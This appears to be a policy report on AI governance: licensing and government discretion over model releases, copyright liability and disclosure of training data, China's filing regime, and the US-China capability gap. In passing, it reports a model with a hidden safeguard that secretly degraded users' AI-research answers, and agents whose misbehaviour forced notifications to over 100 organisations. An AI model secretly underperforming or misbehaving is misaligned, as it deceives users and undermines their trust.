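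Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes the terms, which also cover "future models", so Anthropic took on continuing duties that Congress had never debated.

### Dean Ball's case that a licence already exists

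Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, had concluded that the June order created an informal licensing system as soon as the President signed it. He made the argument in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, after the shutdown. The order's text and officials' public statements suggested that Anthropic could release Fable without permission. Ball thinks any frontier company should nevertheless have known that it needed the government's approval in practice. He blames both sides, and describes Anthropic as naive for relying on the written policy while in open conflict with the administration.

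He compares the episode to an imaginary country with a large drug industry and no FDA. Its officials boast that they don't license drugs, and they offer companies a voluntary safety review. A company skips the review, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without explaining what would get the ban lifted. The real FDA has less freedom, because Congress has listed the grounds on which it can refuse a drug and it must explain a refusal in writing. The company can then appeal inside the agency and eventually in court.

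Other evidence supports Ball's description. Chatham House notes that later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Rinehart likewise calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", in which officials devise the standards in secret. Releasing a model without approval remains lawful until the government finds a power to stop it, so this isn't licensing in the strict sense. But the difference may be small for a developer about to spend heavily on a launch, and under a formal licensing system the developer would at least know what it had to prove.

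Stigler's theory explains this episode badly. The company that had most often asked for regulation suffered, and no competitor clearly gained enough to have organised it. Adam Thierer, who usually writes about the danger of companies using the state, called the order an escalation in the "politicization of AI". Politicization is a separate danger from capture, because an agency free of industry influence could still punish a company for its politics, while a captured agency might treat its favoured companies predictably.

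### Which safeguards address which danger

| Safeguard | Against companies steering the rules | Against political discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Some help, if companies don't write them | Strong |
| Deadlines | Little; they can favour companies if silence means approval | Strong against delay, if silence means approval |
| Published reasons | Some help, because outsiders can spot favours | Strong |
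| Appeals | Weak, unless people other than the developer can appeal | Strong |
| Limits on officials joining the industry | Moderate | None |
| Public record of contacts with officials | Moderate | Moderate |
| Competing private regulators | Uncertain | Moderate |

Written criteria would have helped most in June. If a law had defined how serious a jailbreak must be before the government could suspend a model, Anthropic could have tested Fable against the definition before release, and officials would have had to show that Fable's flaw met it. But companies would lobby hard over the definition, and they know more about jailbreaks than legislators do. If officials published their reasons, independent researchers could check whether they had applied the criteria evenly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

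A company's ability to appeal depends on which power the government uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the general federal law on judicial review. If the June letter rested on that act, as Commerce's export controls usually do, Anthropic could have challenged it in court on few grounds beyond the Constitution. A new AI law with broad appeal rights would do little good if officials could still use export controls instead. Congress would have to stop them from doing so or add a right to appeal those controls.

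Giving developers stronger protection from officials can also weaken enforcement. Anthropic's leaked draft included strict criteria and a full court hearing, which would have protected a developer from a repeat of what happened in June. Critics objected that the hearing would also have delayed an order against a dangerous model. The temporary emergency orders in Anthropic's June framework offer a compromise, provided the judge who reviews them weighs the harm of releasing the model as well as the harm of blocking it.

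Limits on officials moving between government and industry address only industry influence. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but they can join an AI company immediately and advise it in private. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected the companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. A longer ban would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer, but it could also put off the few people with the right skills, many of whom expect to work in the industry again. Higher government salaries would help to recruit them.

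AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries to recommend binding rules for contacts between government and industry. A rule could require officials to record each approach from a company and tell the affected developer about it unless secrecy was essential. This would have covered Jassy's warning, and people would still be free to report a real flaw.

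In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger change. The government would set targets for AI companies, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm. It would license private regulators to work out how to meet those targets, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet the targets. Officials could then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

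Ball likes this division because elected officials are better at some questions than others. When Fable first went on sale, it had a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when people used it for frontier AI research. Anthropic soon backed down after users objected. Ball thinks elected officials are well suited to judge whether secretly degrading a customer's work is fair. But deciding how dangerous a jailbreak is takes time and technical knowledge, and White House officials had little of either in June. A private regulator could have made that assessment with more distance from the President's quarrel with the company.

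The obvious weakness of private regulators is that AI companies would choose and pay them. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that companies and regulators might collude to cheat on the government's goals, and that overseeing the regulators would still need solid public funding. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single agency, but its model doesn't include capture.

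That idea would be hard to test in frontier AI because private regulators would have so few customers. If five regulators served ten developers, each would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later defaulted. The government could assign regulators at random, as Anthropic has suggested for evaluators, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete. A private regulator also could not have kept Fable on sale in June, because the Commerce Department could have issued the same letter whatever the regulator had certified.

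## Whether developers should get copyright protection in return for disclosure

Even if a registry is protected from capture, an honest record of training data can become evidence against the company that files it. A developer that lists a pirate library among its sources tells every author with a book there whom to sue, and supplies part of the proof. If it writes "publicly available data" instead, the authors learn nothing they can use. This is probably one reason developers' summaries under the European and Californian rules are so vague.

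A safe harbour shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under one for AI training, developers that registered a model and disclosed its sources would get some protection from copyright claims. Authors would find out who had used their books, but could do less about it. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that disclosure duties alone can't settle the copyright dispute. If a novelist found her book on a list, a court or legislature would still have to decide whether the developer needed her permission.

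### How section 512 protects websites

Congress struck a similar bargain with websites in 1998. A site that lets users post videos will end up storing some that infringe copyright, and it could owe damages for each one. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act limits a hosting service's liability if the service:

- registers an agent with the US Copyright Office to receive complaints, and renews the registration every three years;
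- promptly removes material when an owner sends a valid notice, or when it learns of the infringement in some other way;
- closes the accounts of repeat infringers;
- earns nothing directly from infringement that it has the power to control.

The owner then cannot get damages from the service, only a limited court order, such as one to block a user. A user who thinks a notice is wrong can object, and the service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

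Registration costs $6, and skipping it can be expensive. In *BWP Media v. Hollywood Fan Sites* (2015), a federal judge in New York refused to protect a company against claims that arose before it had registered an agent. Because registration is worth far more to hosting services than the fee, they don't need the threat of a fine to register.

Much of this would not carry over to AI. A host registers little more than names and addresses, which reveal no infringement. Section 512 also covers material that users chose to upload, whereas a developer usually chooses its own training data. And a host can delete a file in seconds, but a developer can't simply delete a book from a trained model, because training spreads the book's influence across billions of parameters. The developer can drop the book from its dataset, leave it out of the next model and filter answers that reproduce it, but to remove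 its influence reliably from the existing model, it would have to train again without the book. If a new run costs $100 million, paying owners $3,000 a book would be cheaper unless they complained about more than about 33,000 books.

### What American courts have decided

The value of a safe harbour depends on how much liability developers face without one. In the United States, that liability depends mainly on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying (especially whether it transforms the work into something new), the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether training qualifies as fair use.

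In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought such training would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, so neither ruling protects other developers.

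The first American appeal court to consider whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use ruled against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for court decisions to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Ross's contractor used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points, to write about 25,000 memos for training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held on 29 September that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

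Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights holders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the ruling is a weak precedent against a general chatbot. It is a stronger precedent against a developer that trains on a publisher's material to sell the same service as the publisher.

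Ross shut down within a year of the lawsuit, blaming the cost of fighting it, and the appeal ended more than five years later. For a start-up, being able to afford years of litigation may matter more than winning.

The largest case is still open. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the New York Times and other publishers assert 10.8 million works against OpenAI, and that a New York judge is considering whether to decide the question without a trial. The Justice Department has told the judge that training shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, also supports OpenAI. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that nobody could license content at the scale of the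 internet. He adds that courts should not treat getting material from disreputable sources as a separate use. If the judge agrees, Alsup's distinction between training and keeping a pirated library will matter much less in New York.

### What one book can cost

Anthropic settled *Bartz* instead of going to trial over its pirated library. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. This comes to $3,109 a work before lawyers' fees and expenses, about four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

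*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books. It therefore paid for about 7 per cent of them. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference. The settlement also covered only books with a standard catalogue number whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. They had to register before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. Many foreign and self-published authors never register, so they received no payment.

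Under the settlement, owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying for training, but they can still sue over anything Claude writes and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement does not set a precedent for other companies. Still, $3,109 is the best available guide to what a pirated book costs a developer that is caught.

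Suppose a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue and a large developer with $20 billion both trained on the same pirated collection, which contains 100,000 books that meet the settlement's conditions.

| Rate per work | Total | Compared with the start-up's annual revenue | Compared with the large developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual legal minimum | $75 million | 3.8 times | 0.4% |
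| $3,109, the *Bartz* rate | $311 million | 16 times | 1.6% |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $15 billion | 750 times | 75% |

Damages depend on the number of works, not the size of the company, so even the minimum would bankrupt the start-up. Anthropic's whole settlement equaled about two weeks of its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. Lawyers may prefer to sue a company that can pay, which gives a start-up some protection, but investors will ask about the risk before they put in any money.

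The *Bartz* rate would produce a bill of $33.6 billion for the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI case. The actual bill could be much lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a finding of fair use could eliminate the part owed for training.

Disclosing sources can be expensive for a developer. Using the same numbers, suppose the owners of the 100,000 books have a 10 per cent chance of successfully suing the large developer if it keeps its sources secret, and a 50 per cent chance if it publishes them. Publishing raises its expected bill from $31 million to $155 million. The CLEAR Act's penalties for missing notices, at most $2.5 million a year, would cost far less, though a court order to stop using the works might not.

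A developer that bought all its books has an incentive to disclose its sources, because after *Bartz* it can use its receipts as a defence. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) stresses that the 2025 rulings don't excuse unlawful ways of getting or keeping data. Over time, buyers and customers may become suspicious of developers that won't say where their data came from.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

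In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which proposes a similar exchange for legal liability instead of copyright. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, provided the developers publish documents describing how their models work and where they fail.

Legal scholars have sketched a copyright safe harbour, modelled on section 512, with separate conditions for each company in the supply chain. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would choose data carefully and reduce the chance that a model memorises it. Companies selling the finished service would filter its answers and handle complaints.

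This arrangement would appeal to a regulator mainly because copyright owners' lawyers would help check the record. A host that relies on section 512 has to show that it met the conditions. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would have to show that its disclosure was complete, and it could lose its protection if a lawyer found one hidden pirate library. The clinical-trials register had no such mechanism, and officials never imposed its fines.

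Rights holders would probably resist this bargain, because they would have to give up claims while the government gave up nothing. The bills they support would instead add to their claims. The CLEAR Act, for example, would give owners a new ground for suing developers that fail to disclose, as IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains. A government could also limit the protection to developers that met security standards for guarding their models against theft, but it is hard to see why novelists in particular should give up claims to achieve that.

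Entrants would gain more than established companies, since a claim that would bankrupt a start-up is a minor expense for a large developer. The gain depends on how much protection they get. If Congress reduced damages to $200 a work, the amount courts can already award against innocent infringers, the start-up above would still owe $20 million, a year's revenue.

Developers may not want the bargain. OpenAI maintains that training is already lawful, so it would be disclosing its sources in return for protection it thinks it doesn't need. A developer that saw a 20 per cent chance of losing a case over the 100,000 books would value full immunity at about $62 million, and would refuse conditions that cost more. If the New York court rules for OpenAI, that value will fall sharply. Internet providers are already in a similar position. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports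 that the Supreme Court has limited their liability for what their customers copy, so they have less reason to meet section 512's conditions.

A safe harbour that covered pirated data would also put developers that had spent millions on licences at a disadvantage to competitors that had paid nothing. Congress could avoid this by excluding data that a developer knew to be pirated, but developers that had knowingly used such data would then stay silent. Cancelling copyright owners' existing claims might also count as taking their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. A safe harbour for future training is easier to defend, and it would help companies that have yet to enter the market more than those now in court.

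### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a percentage of their global AI revenue into a central fund. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, a government-appointed committee would set the rate, subject to court review, and a non-profit body would distribute the money to owners who had registered their works. Developers already earning money from models trained on copyrighted material would owe royalties retroactively.

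The proposal does not set a rate. At 2 per cent, the start-up in the example would pay $400,000 a year and the large developer $400 million. Developers would pay nothing during training, which the committee intended to help start-ups, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training* (2025) likewise suggests that smaller developers may prefer to pay a share of revenue or profits.

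A royalty on revenue has drawbacks for entrants, though. A start-up would have to pay even while making a loss. A large company that sells AI as part of an office suite could argue that customers were mostly paying for the rest of the suite, whereas a company that sells only a chatbot could not. And if ten countries each charged 2 per cent of global revenue, a developer would owe 20 per cent of its revenue.

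Indian technology companies mostly dislike the plan. Nasscom, an industry body whose members include Google and Microsoft, called the fee a "tax or levy on innovation", according to a news report on LexisNexis. It would prefer that companies could train without paying unless an owner objects. CCIA (2026), the American trade association, asked India to apply any new rule only to future training and only within its borders.

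Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) predicts that Indian start-ups would move to Singapore or the United States. It also warns that foreign developers might leave, as technology platforms dropped news in Canada when the country made them pay for it. Meta did block news there, but Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

Many rights holders object too, mainly because they could no longer refuse to license their work. Storyboard18's *Publishers oppose DPIIT's AI licensing paper* reports that Indian publishers complain that the committee offered no economic analysis, and point to more than 100 voluntary licences worldwide. Spain drafted a system of collective licences, and SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) cites an informal survey there in which authors said they would rather AI companies not license their work at all.

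Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects only large music labels and publishers to earn much from the royalty fund. If the fund collected $2 billion a year and divided it equally among 100 million works, each work would earn $20. A novelist with three books would get $60, and a label with a million recordings would get $20 million. Scaria also asks how a government can sell a licence for something that may not infringe copyright, and thinks it would be more honest to call the royalty a tax on AI.

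A compulsory licence removes much of the penalty for honest disclosure, because a developer that lists a lawfully accessed book admits to nothing illegal. Accounts differ on how much India would ask developers to disclose. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, says they would file a form detailing their datasets, while Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* says the plan rejects dataset disclosure. Both could be right if developers would describe each dataset on the form rather than list the works in it. The plan has stalled. The committee had gone quiet by October 2026 and was months late with its second paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

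### Exceptions that require no registration

Japan, Singapore and the EU let developers copy works for training, within limits, without requiring them to register. Since 2019 Japan has let anyone copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owners. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for computational analysis, including by businesses, if they have lawful access to the work, and a website's terms of use can't override this permission. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the owner generally has to opt out with a signal that software can read.

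| Rule | What the start-up pays | What the large developer pays | What owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit that settles at the *Bartz* rate | $311 million | $311 million | About $3,100 a work before fees, if they registered in time |
| Safe harbour with full immunity | The cost of keeping and publishing records | The same | Knowledge of who used their work |
| India's royalty, at an assumed 2 per cent | $400,000 a year | $400 million a year | A share of the fund, if they register |
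| Japan's exception | Nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Singapore's exception | The price of lawful access | The same | The price of a copy or subscription |
| EU opt-out | Fees for works whose owners opted out | The same | Fees, if they can negotiate them |

Japan's and Singapore's rules are the cheapest for entrants, and technology companies asked the Indian committee for something similar. The EU's opt-out helps entrants less, because the owners of the most valuable collections can withdraw them and sell access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits. Even at $50 million a year, that licence alone would cost two and a half times the start-up's revenue.

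Copyright owners find the opt-out hard to use. An author can put a signal on her own website but not on the copies of her work that other people post. The Indian committee rejected the approach because it leaves creators to search for their work in enormous datasets. Courts are also still working out what the exception covers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI copyright cases, lists two German rulings with different outcomes. A Hamburg court found that the exception covered a non-profit organisation's collection of images. But in a case over song lyrics, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form they could reproduce, and held OpenAI liable.

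These exceptions also affect how much legal risk a developer takes by disclosing its sources honestly. In Japan, a developer that names its sources usually has little to fear, but it has no duty to name them. In the EU, it must publish a summary, and an accurate one could show that it ignored an opt-out. Honest disclosure in the EU is therefore still risky when a developer has used opted-out works, whose owners most want to know about that use.

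## Whether domestic rules would help foreign developers

Opponents of licensing argue that a rule binding only domestic developers would leave the world with just as many powerful models, but more of them would be foreign. A developer that dislikes its own country's copyright rules can train in Japan or Singapore instead, and opponents expect something similar if a government makes large training runs harder. In the United States, the concern is usually about Chinese models, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Even Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block a training run, rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

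The argument combines several effects. Domestic models could be released late while foreign ones stay on schedule. Developers could move their training abroad. Customers could switch to foreign models, most easily to open-weight ones that they can run themselves. A rule may cause one of these effects without the others. For example, a slow review of finished models would delay releases and might lead customers to switch. But if the rule covered every model sold at home, a developer could not avoid it by training abroad.

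If a registry causes no delay, customers have no reason to switch to foreign developers, and companies have little reason to move abroad unless they want to hide what they are training. A foreign competitor could still benefit from stolen registry entries. Apart from these cases, the argument that domestic rules help foreign developers applies to licences, reviews with a waiting period, and registries that require advance notice.

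### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers also face rules of this kind, though people who warn about China often assume they don't. Since 15 August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The law calls this a filing, but in practice it is a licence, because the company can't launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts it.

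The national safety standard that companies must now meet grew out of a technical document of February 2024, which set numerical tests. A provider had to check each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material such as calls to overthrow the state. Staff had to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 per cent of them had to be acceptable. Software such as a keyword filter had to screen a random sample of at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of that sample had to pass. The provider also had to keep records of where the data came from, look for copyright infringement and get consent to use personal information.

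In tests, the finished model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. These tests check content more than danger. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens could pass with 200 billion unacceptable ones, and a few biology papers, which might matter far more to someone building a weapon, would not affect the result.

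The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. This list is separate from the algorithm registry, which has 5,822 entries. A company that builds a service on a model already on the list generally needs only a simpler local registration.

Approval in China can take months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies got permission. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and had to ask other companies what to change.

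There is little evidence on how the system has affected entry, and the official counts leave out companies that failed or never applied. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023 and now compete internationally, so the system hasn't closed the market to new companies. But DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and Moonshot had Alibaba, and a start-up with less money might have found the wait harder.

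China's rule also does not restrict training. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and it does not specifically address publishing a model's parameters. A Chinese company can therefore train its largest model and use it for research without filing anything, and can start on the next one while officials examine the first. This makes China a reasonable precedent for checking models before release but a poor one for a licence to train, which would restrict American developers at a stage when their Chinese competitors are free to proceed.

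### How large the American lead is

Whether the United States would stay ahead despite a delay depends on how large its lead is. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April. It rated the models' ability and the test problems' difficulty on a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

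Other figures from Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with models two months old. It did worse on CAISI's tests, some of which use unpublished problems. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which is about the ratio between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's.

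Private tests can understate what Chinese models can do, because testers often rent the models from companies that run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 itself and reproducing one of the developer's results.

Estimates for hacking ability are similar. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is that far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of Moonshot's model, found it significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. Despite its title, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that an earlier GLM model had matched Anthropic's Mythos only in some kinds of bug-finding.

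Observers give similar figures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A lead of four to nine months therefore seems likely, at least for released models.

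### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computation is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. The working chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

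At 40 per cent of full speed, the Horinger site could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, so China can train models above the American threshold. But a run 25 times larger would occupy the whole site for nearly two and a half years.

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's total computing capacity. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The gap in new production is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will make roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. China partly makes up for this with foreign chips. It also has plenty of electricity, an advantage that Yew and Wen (2026) think could narrow the gap, as they write in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one*.

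Decisions about chip exports could help or hurt foreign developers far more than most rules on domestic developers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would equal 37 Horingers. Amodei wants tighter chip controls alongside the rules he proposes for developers, and Mowshowitz supports the three bills he names.

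### What a delay would change

Suppose every new American model had to wait for a review before release, while Chinese developers released theirs as soon as they were ready.

| Wait before each release | Lead left if it is now 4 months | Lead left if it is now 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a simple registry | 4 months | 8 months |
| 30 days | 3 months | 7 months |
| 90 days | 1 month | 5 months |
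| Ten months, the average for a Class II medical device | None; 6 months behind | None; 2 months behind |

A developer that keeps working during the wait loses the 90 days only once, so its next model also comes out 90 days late, not 180. The table may overstate the loss, because Chinese developers who train on the answers of American models would also have to wait for those models. But the loss would grow if a developer earned so much less that it had to cut its research, or if it could not use its new model to build the next one.

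Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think their estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

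Restricting how a company uses a finished model would have a much larger effect. The group also modelled Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to improve its successors. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Even the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout.

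These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants a far longer slowdown. But the forecasts suggest that a licence would set domestic developers back only slightly if it just delayed the start of a pretraining run, and much more if it barred internal use.

Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a developer that stopped for three months could restore its lead in a little over three more. Haste has also caused setbacks at OpenAI, which has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

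The record since 2023 gives some reason to doubt the speed advantage. If American developers had been working almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily, and it hasn't. Parrack would presumably reply that computation matters more now that AI does much of the research, and that Chinese developers have caught up by copying. China could also pool its computing power in a single project. If the largest American developer had a fifth of the American total, it would then have only 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

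Lifland instead concludes from the short lead that the United States needs an agreement with China if making advanced AI safe takes many years, because no American rule can provide enough time. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might still be a good place to start.

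### Whether large training runs can move abroad

Training a model abroad does not exempt a developer from rules that apply where the model is sold or used. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever they were trained, and New York's registration requirement covers anyone who deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Moving a training run would help a developer only if the rule depended on where the computation took place, and legislators could apply the rule to the company instead.

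Developers would also have few other places to carry out the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. A new site of that size would need land, a power supply and chips that the United States can refuse to export. No company would build one abroad to avoid a $67,000 filing, or even a $2 million compliance programme. A company might do so, however, to avoid a long wait before every training run while expensive chips stood idle.

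A developer can move more easily if someone else has already built the data centre. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equivalent to about a million H100s, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The current amount is already about twelve times Horinger's capacity. American companies could also rent abroad, and Chatham House notes that the United States is investing in data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The engineers could stay in California and control the machines over the internet, though they would arguably still be developing the model in California.

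The United States could make access to chips conditional on other countries adopting equivalent rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a regulation that would have capped chip exports to most countries and controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before most of it was due to take effect. Such a policy is therefore possible but easily reversed.

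How much is lost when a training run moves abroad also depends on where it goes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If the aim is for democracies together to stay ahead, a run that moves from Texas to Norway is a much smaller loss than one that moves to China.

### Which foreign models a domestic rule can reach

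Some customers have switched to Chinese models even without a licensing law. ChinaTechNews reported that in June an earlier GLM model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, which gives access to more than 400 models, and that Microsoft was considering offering Chinese models on its platforms. Price is an obvious attraction. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Customers who want the most capable model still have to buy American, and a 90-day wait would probably not change that, but those who want a cheap, moderately capable model have less reason to wait. June's export controls gave foreign buyers another reason to have an alternative.

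A government can require foreign developers to meet the same conditions if they want to sell in its market. China already does this. Its regulator can have non-compliant foreign services blocked, and under the 2024 technical document, Chinese companies were to build only on foundation models that had completed the filing. An American law could forbid businesses to use unregistered models, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed.

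Applying domestic rules to foreign models would work fairly well for services hosted by large companies like Microsoft, which have American staff and assets that a court can reach. It would work much less well for downloaded models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A criminal with a copy of that model can use it whether or not its developer has registered.

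An American rule cannot govern customers in other countries. A bank in Brazil could choose a Chinese model while an American one was under review. If many customers did this, American developers would lose income they now spend on research.

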